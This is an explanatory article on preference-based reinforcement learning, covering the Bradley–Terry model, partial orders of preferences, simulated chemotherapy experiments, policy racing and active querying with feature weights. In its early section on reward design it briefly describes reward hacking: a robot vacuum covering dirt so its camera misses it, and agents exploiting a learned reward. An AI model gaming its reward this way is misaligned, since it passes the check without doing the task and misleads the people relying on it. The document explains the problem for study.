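# Preference-based reinforcement learning: learning from qualitative judgements, and its need for many comparisons or fixed features

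## Rewards, comparisons and the model that connects them

In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) learns by trial and error. Ordinarily, it learns from a reward, a numerical score for its actions that a designer has to define in advance. Preference-based reinforcement learning methods instead use the answers of an annotator, a person who judges which of two behaviours is better.

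Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the better-known technique that companies use to train chatbots, grew out of it. Kaufmann and colleagues use the newer term more broadly, to also include learning from corrections, numerical scores and advice in plain language, but many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

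### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

A delivery robot has to cross a busy room. At each moment it is in some state (its position, its speed, and where people and furniture are) and it picks an action, such as turning left or braking. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and a segment is any unbroken part of a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to every step, perhaps −1 for each second and −50 for a collision. The return is the sum of those numbers along the trajectory, often with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest average return.

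Everything rests on the numbers, and a small change in them can produce very different behaviour. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, listed four difficulties in writing them:

- Reward hacking: the agent earns the reward without doing the task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up the dirt its camera would otherwise see.
- Reward shaping: the same numbers have to define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and the balance is hard to strike.
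- Infinite penalties: some events, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, call for an infinitely negative reward, which breaks standard algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite one.
- Unknown trade-offs: the designer has to weigh several objectives against one another without knowing the right weights.

Comparisons let people judge behaviour without assigning numerical rewards. Someone who cannot say whether a collision is as bad as 50 lost seconds or 500 may still see at once that one crossing was better than another. She also does not need to be able to perform the task herself, which matters when the robot has many joints and a shape very unlike a human's.

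Two of the difficulties remain in another form, though. An agent can exploit a reward learned from comparisons just as it can exploit a written one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training to prevent this. The annotator also now has to make the unknown trade-off herself, weighing speed against safety every time she answers.

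### What the annotator compares

An annotator can compare actions, states or whole trajectories, and the choice largely settles whether she or the algorithm does the hard part.

Suppose the annotator compares actions, such as whether a robot in front of a pillar should go left or right. Learning is then easy, because the algorithm only has to take the preferred action in every state and generalise to states nobody asked about, but the comparisons are hard to make, because the annotator has to foresee how each choice turns out in the long run. If she judges only the immediate effect, her answers are difficult to use, because the algorithm cannot trade off a preference for left over right at the pillar against a preference for braking at the door.

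Comparing states (is it better to be by the door or behind the table?) relates distant parts of the room to each other and spares her from weighing individual actions, but she still has to estimate what will follow. The algorithm also needs a model of which actions lead to which states before it can turn her answers into a policy. Here too, short-sighted answers leave open whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than many visits to a fairly good one.

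With trajectories, she watches two complete crossings and picks the better one. Wirth and colleagues judged this the least demanding kind of question for the annotator, and it was already the most widely used. It is also the most general, because a comparison of two actions is a comparison of two trajectories one step long. But it is harder for the algorithm, which gets a single answer about crossings of 200 steps and has to work out which steps led to that answer. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

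Some methods avoid the problem by scoring each trajectory as a whole. The others assume that the annotator judges a trajectory by the sum of the rewards for its steps. Many comparisons can then show which steps made a trajectory worse. If the robot tends to brush past a chair in the losing crossings but not in the winning ones, the best-fitting rewards will be low for those moments. The assumption fails when the annotator responds to something missing from the algorithm's description of the state, because no sum over the described steps will then reproduce her judgement.

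Trajectories that begin in different states are harder to compare, because the annotator may be favouring a lucky start rather than good driving. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds that generally began in different states, and their agents learned most of the tasks. Wirth and colleagues cover this method in their survey, so their statement that they knew of no algorithm able to deal with different starting states looks too strong.

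### What the algorithm learns from the answers

The most direct approach is to learn a policy from the answers without first estimating an intermediate quantity such as a reward function. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, or a probability distribution over them, and shifts it towards policies whose behaviour agrees with the answers. But if the method ranks policies by comparing their trajectories directly, each new pair of policies needs fresh answers, and the number of questions grows quickly.

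A second approach is to learn the preference relation itself by training a classifier to predict which of two actions the annotator would favour in a given state. The policy then takes the action that wins the most pairwise votes.

Most work since 2017 has taken the remaining approach, learning a utility function that gives preferred trajectories higher numbers. When a trajectory's utility is the sum of scores for its individual steps, the function that gives those scores is a reward model, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. This approach is attractive because a utility function also scores behaviour the annotator never saw. Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. However, errors in the estimated utility carry over into the policy.

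### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a utility function, the algorithm needs an assumption about how utilities give rise to answers. People contradict themselves, so the assumption has to concern probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard reward model from this by writing each strength as the exponential of a score that can take any value. With U for that score, the formula becomes

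P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

The probability that one option is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference in their utilities. Equal utilities give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 1 / (1 + 0.05), or 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

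Fitting runs the formula backwards. The algorithm looks for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = − Σ log P(preferred option over rejected option),

with one term for each comparison. The size of a term depends on how confident the prediction was and whether the annotator agreed with it:

| U(A) − U(B) | Predicted chance of A | Loss if she picks A | Loss if she picks B |
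|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When two utilities differ by 3, an unexpected answer adds about sixty times as much to the loss as an expected one, so the fit changes most where the model gave the observed answer a low probability. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half an answer in each direction, which pulls the two utilities together.

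The model estimates how strong a preference is from the annotator's inconsistency. If she picks A in 73 of 100 repetitions, the fitted difference is about 1. If she picks A every time, her answers show only that A is better, and the fitted difference grows without limit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this matters. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is better than the safe action on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent annotator who compares outcomes will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so her answers cannot settle which action is right.

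Annotators also make mistakes on easy comparisons, but the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the difference in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With a difference of 3, the predicted probability of choosing the higher-reward option then falls from 95% to 91%, and it cannot exceed 95% at any difference.

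The formula uses only the difference in utility, so some changes to the reward do not affect the predicted preferences. If both segments have k steps, adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises both returns by k × c and leaves the difference unchanged. For example, two ten-step segments with returns of 6 and 5 give a 73% preference for the first. Adding 2 to every step makes the returns 26 and 25, which again gives 73%. The zero of the reward therefore cannot be determined from comparisons of equal-length segments, however many the annotator answers. This does not hold for segments of different lengths. If the second segment had twelve steps, its return would rise from 5 to 29, and the predicted preference for the first would fall from 73% to 5%. Changing the scale of the rewards also affects the prediction. Doubling every reward in the original example would double the difference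 and raise the prediction from 73% to 88%.

The missing zero is harmless in tasks that always last the same number of steps, since the constant then changes every policy's return by the same amount. In tasks of varying length, it can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a target. Shifting the reward to +1 per step leaves the predicted answers unchanged, but the best policy is then to avoid the target forever. In their experiments on such tasks, reward learning based on summed rewards performed extremely badly until they added a fix. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the learned rewards to average zero, which sets the zero point by convention rather than from the annotator's judgements.

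### Ties and missing rankings

The Bradley–Terry model puts every behaviour somewhere on a single line, from worse to better. Whether an annotator's preferences fit on a line is another matter. Consider four crossings of the room:

| Crossing | Time | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 50 cm |
| B | 30 seconds | 40 cm |
| C | 15 seconds | 10 cm |
| D (A's mirror image) | 20 seconds | 50 cm |

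An annotator who cares only about time can rank every pair: C is best, A and D tie, and B comes last. Her preferences form a total preorder, which is a total order that allows ties. Another annotator cares about time and safety but has no rate of exchange between them. She prefers A to B, which is slower and passes closer to people. She is indifferent between A and D, meaning that she judges them equally good. A and C are incomparable for her because C is faster and A is safer, and she judges them neither better or worse than each other nor equally good. Her preferences form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A small improvement shows how indifference and incomparability differ. If D were one second faster, she would prefer it to A, but if C were one second faster, she still could not rank it against A.

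In decision theory, completeness is the requirement that every pair of options have a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that people often lack complete preferences and do not need them. Some gaps close once a person learns more or thinks harder, but others may never close. The entry's example is someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

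Single utility numbers cannot show that two outcomes are incomparable, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Christiano and colleagues let annotators say that they could not compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the data. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat "incomparable" as a fourth possible answer beside better, worse and equal. They note that the Bradley–Terry model, which allows only better and worse, is still the most common choice.

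### The verdict of 2017

Wirth and colleagues concluded that preference-based reinforcement learning is a suitable tool for learning from qualitative rewards, but that its methods need either many comparisons or a well-defined feature space. A feature space is the list of measured quantities that describe a trajectory to the algorithm. If the delivery robot's designer knows that only time and distance to people matter, the algorithm may have just two weights to learn and need few answers. If it starts from camera images, it also has to learn from the answers what matters. Wirth and colleagues had reservations about both options, because choosing good features takes expert knowledge that the method was supposed to make less necessary, and human answers take time and effort to collect. Neural reward models, only months old at the time, handled larger problems but needed more comparisons. Nearly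 all the methods also assumed a total order, and none of those that learned a utility function could offer a set of Pareto-optimal policies (policies that no alternative matches on every objective and beats on at least one) when behaviours were incomparable. It was unclear from the survey how much of this was due to learning from comparisons itself and how much to the algorithms of 2017.

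## 2011 to 2014: learning from qualitative outcomes without numbers

One of the two groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 always allowed for pairs of behaviours that people cannot rank. The group set out its full framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012). The framework starts from a single relation between trajectories, "at least as good as", which can hold in one direction (a preference), in both (indifference) or in neither (incomparability).

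### From ranked trajectories to ranked policies

Most environments are partly random, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing two probability distributions over trajectories. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this by averaging the returns of each policy's trajectories, but qualitative outcomes have no numerical returns to average.

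Fürnkranz and colleagues used stochastic dominance instead. When outcomes can all be ranked from worst to best, one distribution dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or a better one. They extended this to a partial order by adapting a definition Massey published in 1987. For each trajectory, they take the set of all trajectories at least as good as it and compare the probability of that set under the two policies. One policy dominates the other if it gives every such set at least as high a probability.

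Their example has four trajectories. A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C are in the middle, with no ranking between them.

| Trajectory | Chance under policy P | Chance under policy Q | This or better, under P | This or better, under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

"B or better" includes B and D but not C, so its probability under P is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. P's probability is at least as high as Q's in every row, so P dominates Q. This comparison does not require ranking B against C or saying how much better D is than A. In this case, any utilities that respect the order would also give P the higher average.

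That agreement is not guaranteed. Suppose A is the worst outcome, D is the best, and B and C fall between them but can't be ranked against each other. One policy produces A or D with equal chance, and another produces B or C with equal chance. Both have a 50% chance of "B or better" and a 50% chance of "C or better", but only the first ever reaches D. The first policy therefore dominates, even though it ends in the worst outcome half the time. If B and C are almost as good as D, most people would choose the second. Massey's definition allows other collections of sets. Adding the set of everything better than A would stop the first policy from dominating, because its chance of an outcome in that set is 50% and the second policy's is 100%. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose the simpler collection, with one set per trajectory, as one reasonable option.

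Dominance also leaves many policies unranked. If one policy always produces B and another always produces C, neither dominates the other. The same is true if one always produces B and the other produces D nine times in ten and A otherwise. There is usually no single best policy, so Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. Removing the optimal policies and repeating the procedure gives the second-best actions, and so on.

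### Preference-based approximate policy iteration

The algorithm in the same paper does not test policies for dominance. It compares actions, and it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state:

1. Start with a random policy and draw a sample of states.
2. In each state, pick two actions. For each one, simulate taking that action and then following the current policy to the end. A simulated run of this kind is called a roll-out. Repeat it several times.
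3. Compare the roll-outs of the two actions in pairs and count how often each action wins.
4. Apply a sign test, which gives the probability of such a lopsided count if both actions were equally likely to win. If this probability is low enough, record that one action is better than the other in this state. Otherwise record nothing.
5. Use the records to train a label ranker, a model that takes a state and puts all the available actions in order. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained one classifier for each pair of actions and added up the classifiers' votes.
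6. Make the top-ranked action in each state the new policy and return to step 2, stopping when the policy barely changes or after ten rounds.

Incomparable roll-outs cause no difficulty in principle, because they add to neither count, but they leave less data for the test. With ten pairs of roll-outs and a 10% significance level, a one-sided sign test requires at least eight wins against two. If only four pairs have a winner, all four have to go the same way, and if only three do, no result is significant.

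The algorithm builds on an older one that learns from a state only when a single action clearly beats all the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the two on standard control tasks with numerical rewards. In one task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With nine throttle settings to choose from, the older method could use 15% of the sampled states and theirs could use 54%. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the figures were 27% and 78%. Comparisons were useful even though numerical rewards were available, because it takes less evidence to show that one action is better than another than to show that it is the best of nine.

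### The simulated cancer trial

For a task without natural rewards, Fürnkranz and colleagues turned to a chemotherapy simulation that Zhao and colleagues had published in 2009. Each simulated patient has a tumour size and a toxicity level, which measures how much the treatment is harming them. Every month for six months, the policy chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The two quantities then change as follows:

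change in tumour size = 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

change in toxicity = 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

The right-hand side of the equations uses the starting value of toxicity or tumour size whenever the current value is lower. A tumour that reaches zero does not return. The risk of death grows exponentially with the sum of tumour size and toxicity.

Suppose a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the maximum dose, tumour size falls to 0.98 and toxicity rises to 1.25. After a month on a dose of 0.1, tumour size rises to 2.06 and toxicity falls to 0.17. The sum is 2.23 in both cases, because changing the dose moves the two quantities by equal amounts in opposite directions. The risk of dying in that month depends on the sum, so it is also the same, at about 16%. The dose affects survival only through later months, or by clearing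 the tumour altogether.

Zhao and colleagues had used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of −60 for a death and +15 for a patient whose tumour had gone. A death therefore weighed as much as four of these bonuses, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify a ratio of four rather than forty. The full reward function required four thresholds and eight scores, and they noted that these choices strongly influenced the results.

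Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two treatment histories:

- If the patient survives in one history and dies in the other, survival is preferred.
- If the patient dies in both, the histories are incomparable.
- If the patient survives in both, one history is preferred when it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and better on one of them. If each is better on one, the histories are incomparable.

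The experiment used 1,000 simulated patients for training, whose starting tumour size and toxicity were random numbers between 0 and 2, with four possible doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). In each state, the simulator produced ten pairs of roll-outs for every pair of doses. Four doses make six pairs, so each state required 60 comparisons. Sampling one state per patient would require 60,000 comparisons in a single round.

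They then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, against the four constant doses and a policy that picked doses at random. None of the six policies was better than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size, so all of them, even random dosing, were Pareto optimal within this group. However, giving some patients one constant dose and others a different one could beat random dosing on both measures, while no such mixture could beat the learned policy on both. The learned policy also had the best average rank for survival, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, although ranks do not show how many more patients survived.

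The simulator supplied the preferences in this trial by applying the rule instantly and without mistakes, so no doctor or patient compared anything. The rule also assumed in advance that death, toxicity and tumour size were what mattered, which amounts to a very small feature space. The experiment shows that an algorithm can learn a sensible policy from a partial order, without a numerical trade-off between toxicity and tumour size. It does not test whether doctors would find such comparisons easy or answer them consistently, and the simulation does not represent any particular cancer.

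The baselines were also weak. A policy that responds to the patient's state can clear the tumour and then cut the dose, which a constant policy cannot do. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not compare their policy with the reward-based one from 2009, which would have been more informative.

The algorithm also trades toxicity off against tumour size, which the rule avoids. The label ranker puts the four doses in a total order and the policy takes the top one. This single compromise depends on which comparisons happened to pass the sign test, rather than on anyone's deliberate choice.

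Putting survival first in the comparison rule also does not guarantee that the policy will put it first. Suppose that every patient survives under one treatment, while under another 10% die and the rest end up with slightly lower toxicity and a slightly smaller tumour. The second treatment wins 90% of the comparisons, so an algorithm that counts wins will choose it. Stochastic dominance would leave the two treatments unranked. The rule removes the arbitrary −60 for a death, but a death now counts as one lost comparison, the same as slightly higher toxicity and a slightly larger tumour.

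### Racing policies against each other

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, compared whole policies rather than actions. They started from evolutionary search, which creates variants of the current policies, keeps the best and repeats. The search uses only the ranking of the candidates, not their scores, so comparisons can replace rewards if they produce a reliable ranking.

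The algorithm ranks the candidate policies with a race. Each policy generates trajectories, and the algorithm compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from another. The share of wins estimates the probability that the first policy does better, with a confidence interval. The algorithm stops comparing two policies once the interval excludes 50%, or once it has determined whether each of them belongs among the best, so more of the effort goes into pairs that are hard to tell apart.

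Even so, races take many comparisons. In their cancer experiment, Busa-Fekete and colleagues raced seven candidates at a time and kept three, with at most 100 trajectories per policy and a 20% error allowance. Even at that limit, their basic formula gives an interval of 23 percentage points either way, so a policy has to win about 73% of its comparisons with a rival to count as better, though they used somewhat tighter intervals in practice. Two policies with 100 trajectories each yield 10,000 comparisons, and seven policies form 21 pairs, so one generation can take up to 210,000 comparisons. That many are feasible in a simulator but not for a human annotator. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggested training a model to replace the annotator on some of the questions.

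The comparison results also do not carry over to new policies. A win probability applies only to one pair of policies, and P may not usually beat R even if P usually beats Q and Q usually beats R. The next generation consists of new policies whose trajectories nobody has compared, so the comparisons have to start over.

Incomparable trajectories increase the number of comparisons needed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues gave each side half a point for them. Suppose P wins 30 of 100 comparisons, Q wins 10, and 60 are incomparable. P then scores 60% and Q scores 40%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the algorithm only has to check whether a policy is above or below 50%. But P won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, and a score of 60% is much harder to distinguish from 50% than 75% would be. The half point also makes incomparable trajectories look the same as equally good ones, which is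 a separate problem.

Such pairs can be common, as the cancer simulation shows. The rule does not rank two deaths, so if a share p of patients die, the probability that two histories are incomparable is at least p². In Busa-Fekete and colleagues' first experiment, fewer than 20% of patients survived under any method, so at least 64% of the pairs could not be ranked. The 2012 trial used the same formula for the risk of death and very similar settings, so it probably also had many incomparable pairs.

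This comparison included stronger competitors, such as two methods trained on the numerical reward. The racing method was Pareto optimal among the policies tested. With fewer than 4,000 training episodes, both preference-based methods (racing and the 2012 algorithm) kept more patients alive than the reward-based ones. Busa-Fekete and colleagues then changed the simulation so that fewer patients died. The preference-based methods had the highest survival rates in this version, but they earned no more reward than constant or random dosing. Busa-Fekete and colleagues took this as a sign that the reward did not represent the real objective. That is plausible for survival, but the result also shows that the reward and the rule define different goals, and the simulation cannot determine which one a doctor would endorse.

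### Cycles among policies

Ranking policies by win probability has a deeper problem: the ranking can go round in a circle. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, illustrate it with three unusual dice. Think of each die as a policy and of the number rolled as the quality of the outcome:

| Policy | Possible outcomes |
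|---|---|
| X | 4 (five times in six) or 1 (once in six) |
| Y | 3 (five times in six) or 6 (once in six) |
| Z | 2 or 5 (equally likely) |

X beats Y with probability 25/36, or 69%. Y beats Z with probability 7/12, or 58%, and Z beats X with the same probability. Whichever policy the agent picks, another beats it more often than not. This cycle arises because the method counts wins and ignores their size, not because some outcomes are incomparable. Every pair of outcomes here has a clear ranking. All three policies have an average outcome of 3.5, so an agent that maximised the average would be indifferent between them.

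Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call this a crucial issue because "the best policy" no longer has a clear meaning. Busa-Fekete and colleagues looked for a remedy in social choice theory, the study of voting, where majorities can form the same kind of cycle. They treated policies as candidates and comparisons as votes. A Condorcet winner, a candidate that no other candidate beats head to head, may not exist. But there is always a Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. The Smith set for the three dice contains all three.

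The race has to pick a fixed number of policies, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked them by Copeland score, the number of rivals that each policy beats. Members of the Smith set always have the highest scores. If three of seven policies are in the Smith set, each of the three beats at least the four outside it. A policy outside the set loses to all three members, so it can beat at most the other three outside it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that, with enough trajectories and no exact 50% ties, the race is very likely to return the whole Smith set if it fits within the fixed number, or part of it if it does not.

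This determines which policies to keep but not which one to use. X, Y and Z each beat one rival, so their Copeland scores are equal. The score also depends on which other policies are in the race, so adding a weak policy can change the order of two strong ones. The proof covers only a single race and does not guarantee that the whole search finds good policies.

Another remedy is to choose a policy at random. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) analyses the problem as a game in which two players each pick a policy and the better outcome wins. Such a game always has an equilibrium, a mixture of policies that wins at least as often as it loses against any policy. For the dice, the mixture is X with probability 3/13, Y with 3/13 and Z with 7/13, with one policy drawn at the start of each episode. The 2015 method requires a known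 model of the environment, while the 2016 method learns the mixture by trial and error.

Whether this is a good solution depends on the task. In one of the 2016 examples, a racing driver wants to beat other drivers on the same track, so the chance of winning is what matters. In a hospital, the mixture would mean assigning treatments by lottery, and whichever one a patient drew, some other treatment would usually have done better.

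### Later medical work

Few medical researchers took up these methods in the years that followed. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, found only a handful of medical studies that used preferences or several objectives, and still cited −60 for a death and +15 for a cure as examples of rewards in cancer treatment. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method closer to the rule of 2012. It learns several reward functions in order of priority, so that a lower one matters only when those above it do not settle the comparison. In a clinical example, it predicted new comparisons better than methods that learn a single reward, as expected, because the comparisons came from a program with two reward functions built into it. The advantage shrank when a single reward function generated the comparisons.

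More recent work differs mainly in where the preferences come from. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong and Wang (2026) use a questionnaire to estimate how much weight each patient gives to a treatment's effectiveness and to avoiding its side effects. A weight of 0.75 on effectiveness makes it count three times as much as avoiding side effects. The weights can change from one stage of treatment to the next. This requires little of patients, who never have to judge a whole course of treatment, but it assumes that everyone would trade one outcome for the other at some rate. Zhong and Wang tested the method only in simulations. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating doctors' decisions to override an AI system's advice as preferences, while separately estimating how competent each doctor is to judge.

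*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses real hospital records from 25,370 stays in intensive care. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each trajectory covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 48 measurements of the patient's condition and 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

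Instead of asking doctors to compare patients, Tan and colleagues had a language model read the summary written when each patient left hospital or died. It scored the course of the illness from 1 to 5:

- 1: a sudden death that might have been avoidable
- 2: a drawn-out or unavoidable death
- 3: survival with severe lasting damage
- 4: partial recovery
- 5: good recovery

Tan and colleagues then paired patients with different scores, labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, and fitted a reward model with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in scores and to pairs whose summaries contained more information about sepsis treatment.

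The scores seem reliable. Three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries, and on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with the language model at 0.910 and with one another at 0.917. But the model rated each case on its own, as instructed, so nobody compared two patients. The preferences come from a numerical scale with five levels, which ranks or ties every pair. The 2012 rule left two deaths incomparable, but this scale ranks them if one was sudden and the other was not. The patients also differ in how ill they were on arrival. Someone with a mild case may score 5 whatever the doctors did, which can lead the reward model to overrate the treatment.

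The learned reward was more closely related to recovery than a reward based only on survival was. Its correlation with the number of days without organ support was 0.48, against 0.38 for the survival reward, but its correlation with death was slightly weaker, at −0.57 against −0.64. Tan and colleagues trained policies on both rewards using only existing records. They could not try the policies on patients, so they checked whether patients did worse when their doctors' decisions differed more from a policy's recommendations, and found that they did. With the learned reward, this link was about as strong for deaths as with the survival reward, and stronger for recovery. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

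This is not good evidence that following the policy would help. Doctors give more fluids and vasopressors to patients who are getting worse, and those patients are more likely to die. The learned policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so it will disagree most with doctors whose patients started out mildly ill and then deteriorated. Disagreement would then be associated with bad outcomes even if the policy's advice were useless. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for what happened afterwards, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish cause and effect.

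## 2011 to 2017: few questions in a feature space fixed beforehand

The other group of 2011, three researchers in France, wanted to train swarms of robots with few enough comparisons for a person to make. Like most researchers up to 2017, they described every trajectory by a list of measured features, so the algorithm only had to learn how much each feature mattered.

### A weight for each feature

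The most common choice, according to Wirth and colleagues, was a linear utility function. It multiplies each feature of a trajectory by a weight and adds up the results:

U(trajectory) = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

For the delivery robot, the features could be the crossing time in seconds and the closest distance to a person in centimetres. Two sets of weights then rank three of the earlier crossings differently:

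| Crossing | Time | Closest distance | Utility with weights −1 and 0.2 | Utility with weights −1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 50 cm | −10 | −15 |
| B | 30 seconds | 40 cm | −22 | −26 |
| C | 15 seconds | 10 cm | −13 | −14 |

Asking the annotator to compare A with C shows which set is wrong. A takes 5 seconds longer and stays 40 cm further away, so if she prefers A, 40 cm must be worth more to her than 5 seconds. With a weight of −1 per second, the weight per centimetre must exceed 0.125. The answer also applies to trajectories she has never seen, and implies, for example, that she would accept a delay of 10 seconds for another 80 cm. An annotator who has no rate of exchange between speed and safety does not fit this model.

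### What each answer rules out

Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged, so a perfectly consistent annotator's answers can determine only the direction of the weights, not their size. With two features, this direction is an angle on a circle. The answer about A and C rules out every direction on one side of the line that passes through the circle's centre at right angles to the difference in features (5 seconds and 40 cm).

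The first answer therefore leaves 180 of the 360 degrees. If each later question halves the remaining directions, the second answer leaves 90 degrees, the third 45, the eighth 1.4 and the ninth 0.7, so nine answers are enough to fix the trade-off to within one degree.

With three features, the circle becomes a sphere and each answer cuts it with a plane through the centre. The surface of a sphere measures about 41,253 square degrees, so it takes 16 halvings to get down to a single square degree. The same calculation works for any number of features:

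| Features | Answers needed if all are correct | Minimum if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 29 |
| 5 | 29 | 53 |
| 15 | 85 | 159 |

Each extra feature requires only about six more answers if every answer is correct. If 10% of answers are wrong, the number needed nearly doubles, because each answer carries 0.53 bits of information instead of 1.

Learning from real annotators takes more questions than this. To halve the set of possible weights, a question must compare two trajectories whose features differ in exactly the right proportions, and the robot may be unable to produce them. Annotators also make more errors as learning goes on, because once the algorithm has estimated the weights fairly well, a question that halves the remaining set has to compare two trajectories of almost equal utility. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a utility difference of 0.1 gives only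 a 52.5% chance of the right answer.

A designer can also save questions by supplying what she already knows. If she knows that less time and more distance are always better, only a quarter of the circle of possible weight directions remains, which saves two answers. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) did this for a simulated car by defining four driving features so that higher values were always better and allowing no negative weights. This left one sixteenth of the possible directions, a reduction that would otherwise take four perfect answers.

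### Searching for a better trajectory

In swarm robotics, the designer knows how the whole swarm should behave, but doesn't know what reward to give each robot and cannot demonstrate the behaviour. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) presents a method for this problem in which the robot shows one new trajectory at a time and the annotator says whether it is better than the best one so far. The algorithm uses active querying, choosing each new trajectory based on the expected gain from the annotator's answer.

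Akrour and colleagues measured this gain by the expected utility of selection. The algorithm considers all the weights that fit the answers so far. For each set of weights, it takes the utility of the new trajectory or of the current best, whichever is higher, and then it averages the results. Suppose two sets of weights are still possible and equally likely, and the current best trajectory has a utility of 5 under both:

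| New trajectory | Utility under the first set | Utility under the second set | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Z | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.05 |

The algorithm shows Y, although Y's average utility of 4.5 is lower than that of the current best. If the annotator likes Y, the robot gains 4, and if she does not, it keeps what it had. A consistent annotator's answer about Z would give just as much information about the weights, but the robot could gain almost nothing from it.

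With many features, averaging over all possible weights takes too much computation. Akrour and colleagues replaced the average with two fitted sets of weights, one assuming that the new trajectory wins and one assuming that it loses. The better an assumption fits the earlier answers, the more its set counts. On artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, this shortcut came close to a direct estimate of the average, but its advantage over asking random questions shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

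In this method, a clustering algorithm rather than a designer defines the features. It groups similar sensor and motor readings, and each feature is the share of time that a trajectory spends in one group. New groups can appear during learning, but older answers stay valid because the earlier trajectories spent no time in the new groups. The method works without knowledge of the task, but it ignores the order of events, so a robot that picks up a parcel and then drives may have the same features as one that drives first.

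Akrour and colleagues tested the method on the car in the valley and on a 12-month version of the cancer simulation, with a program giving the answers. In the cancer task, the program chose whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. This rule ranks every pair, so no two histories could be incomparable, as some were in the earlier trial. The benchmark was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. It found an optimal policy in the second round on the cancer task and after seven rounds on average with the car. The preference-based method caught up after 15 comparisons on both tasks.

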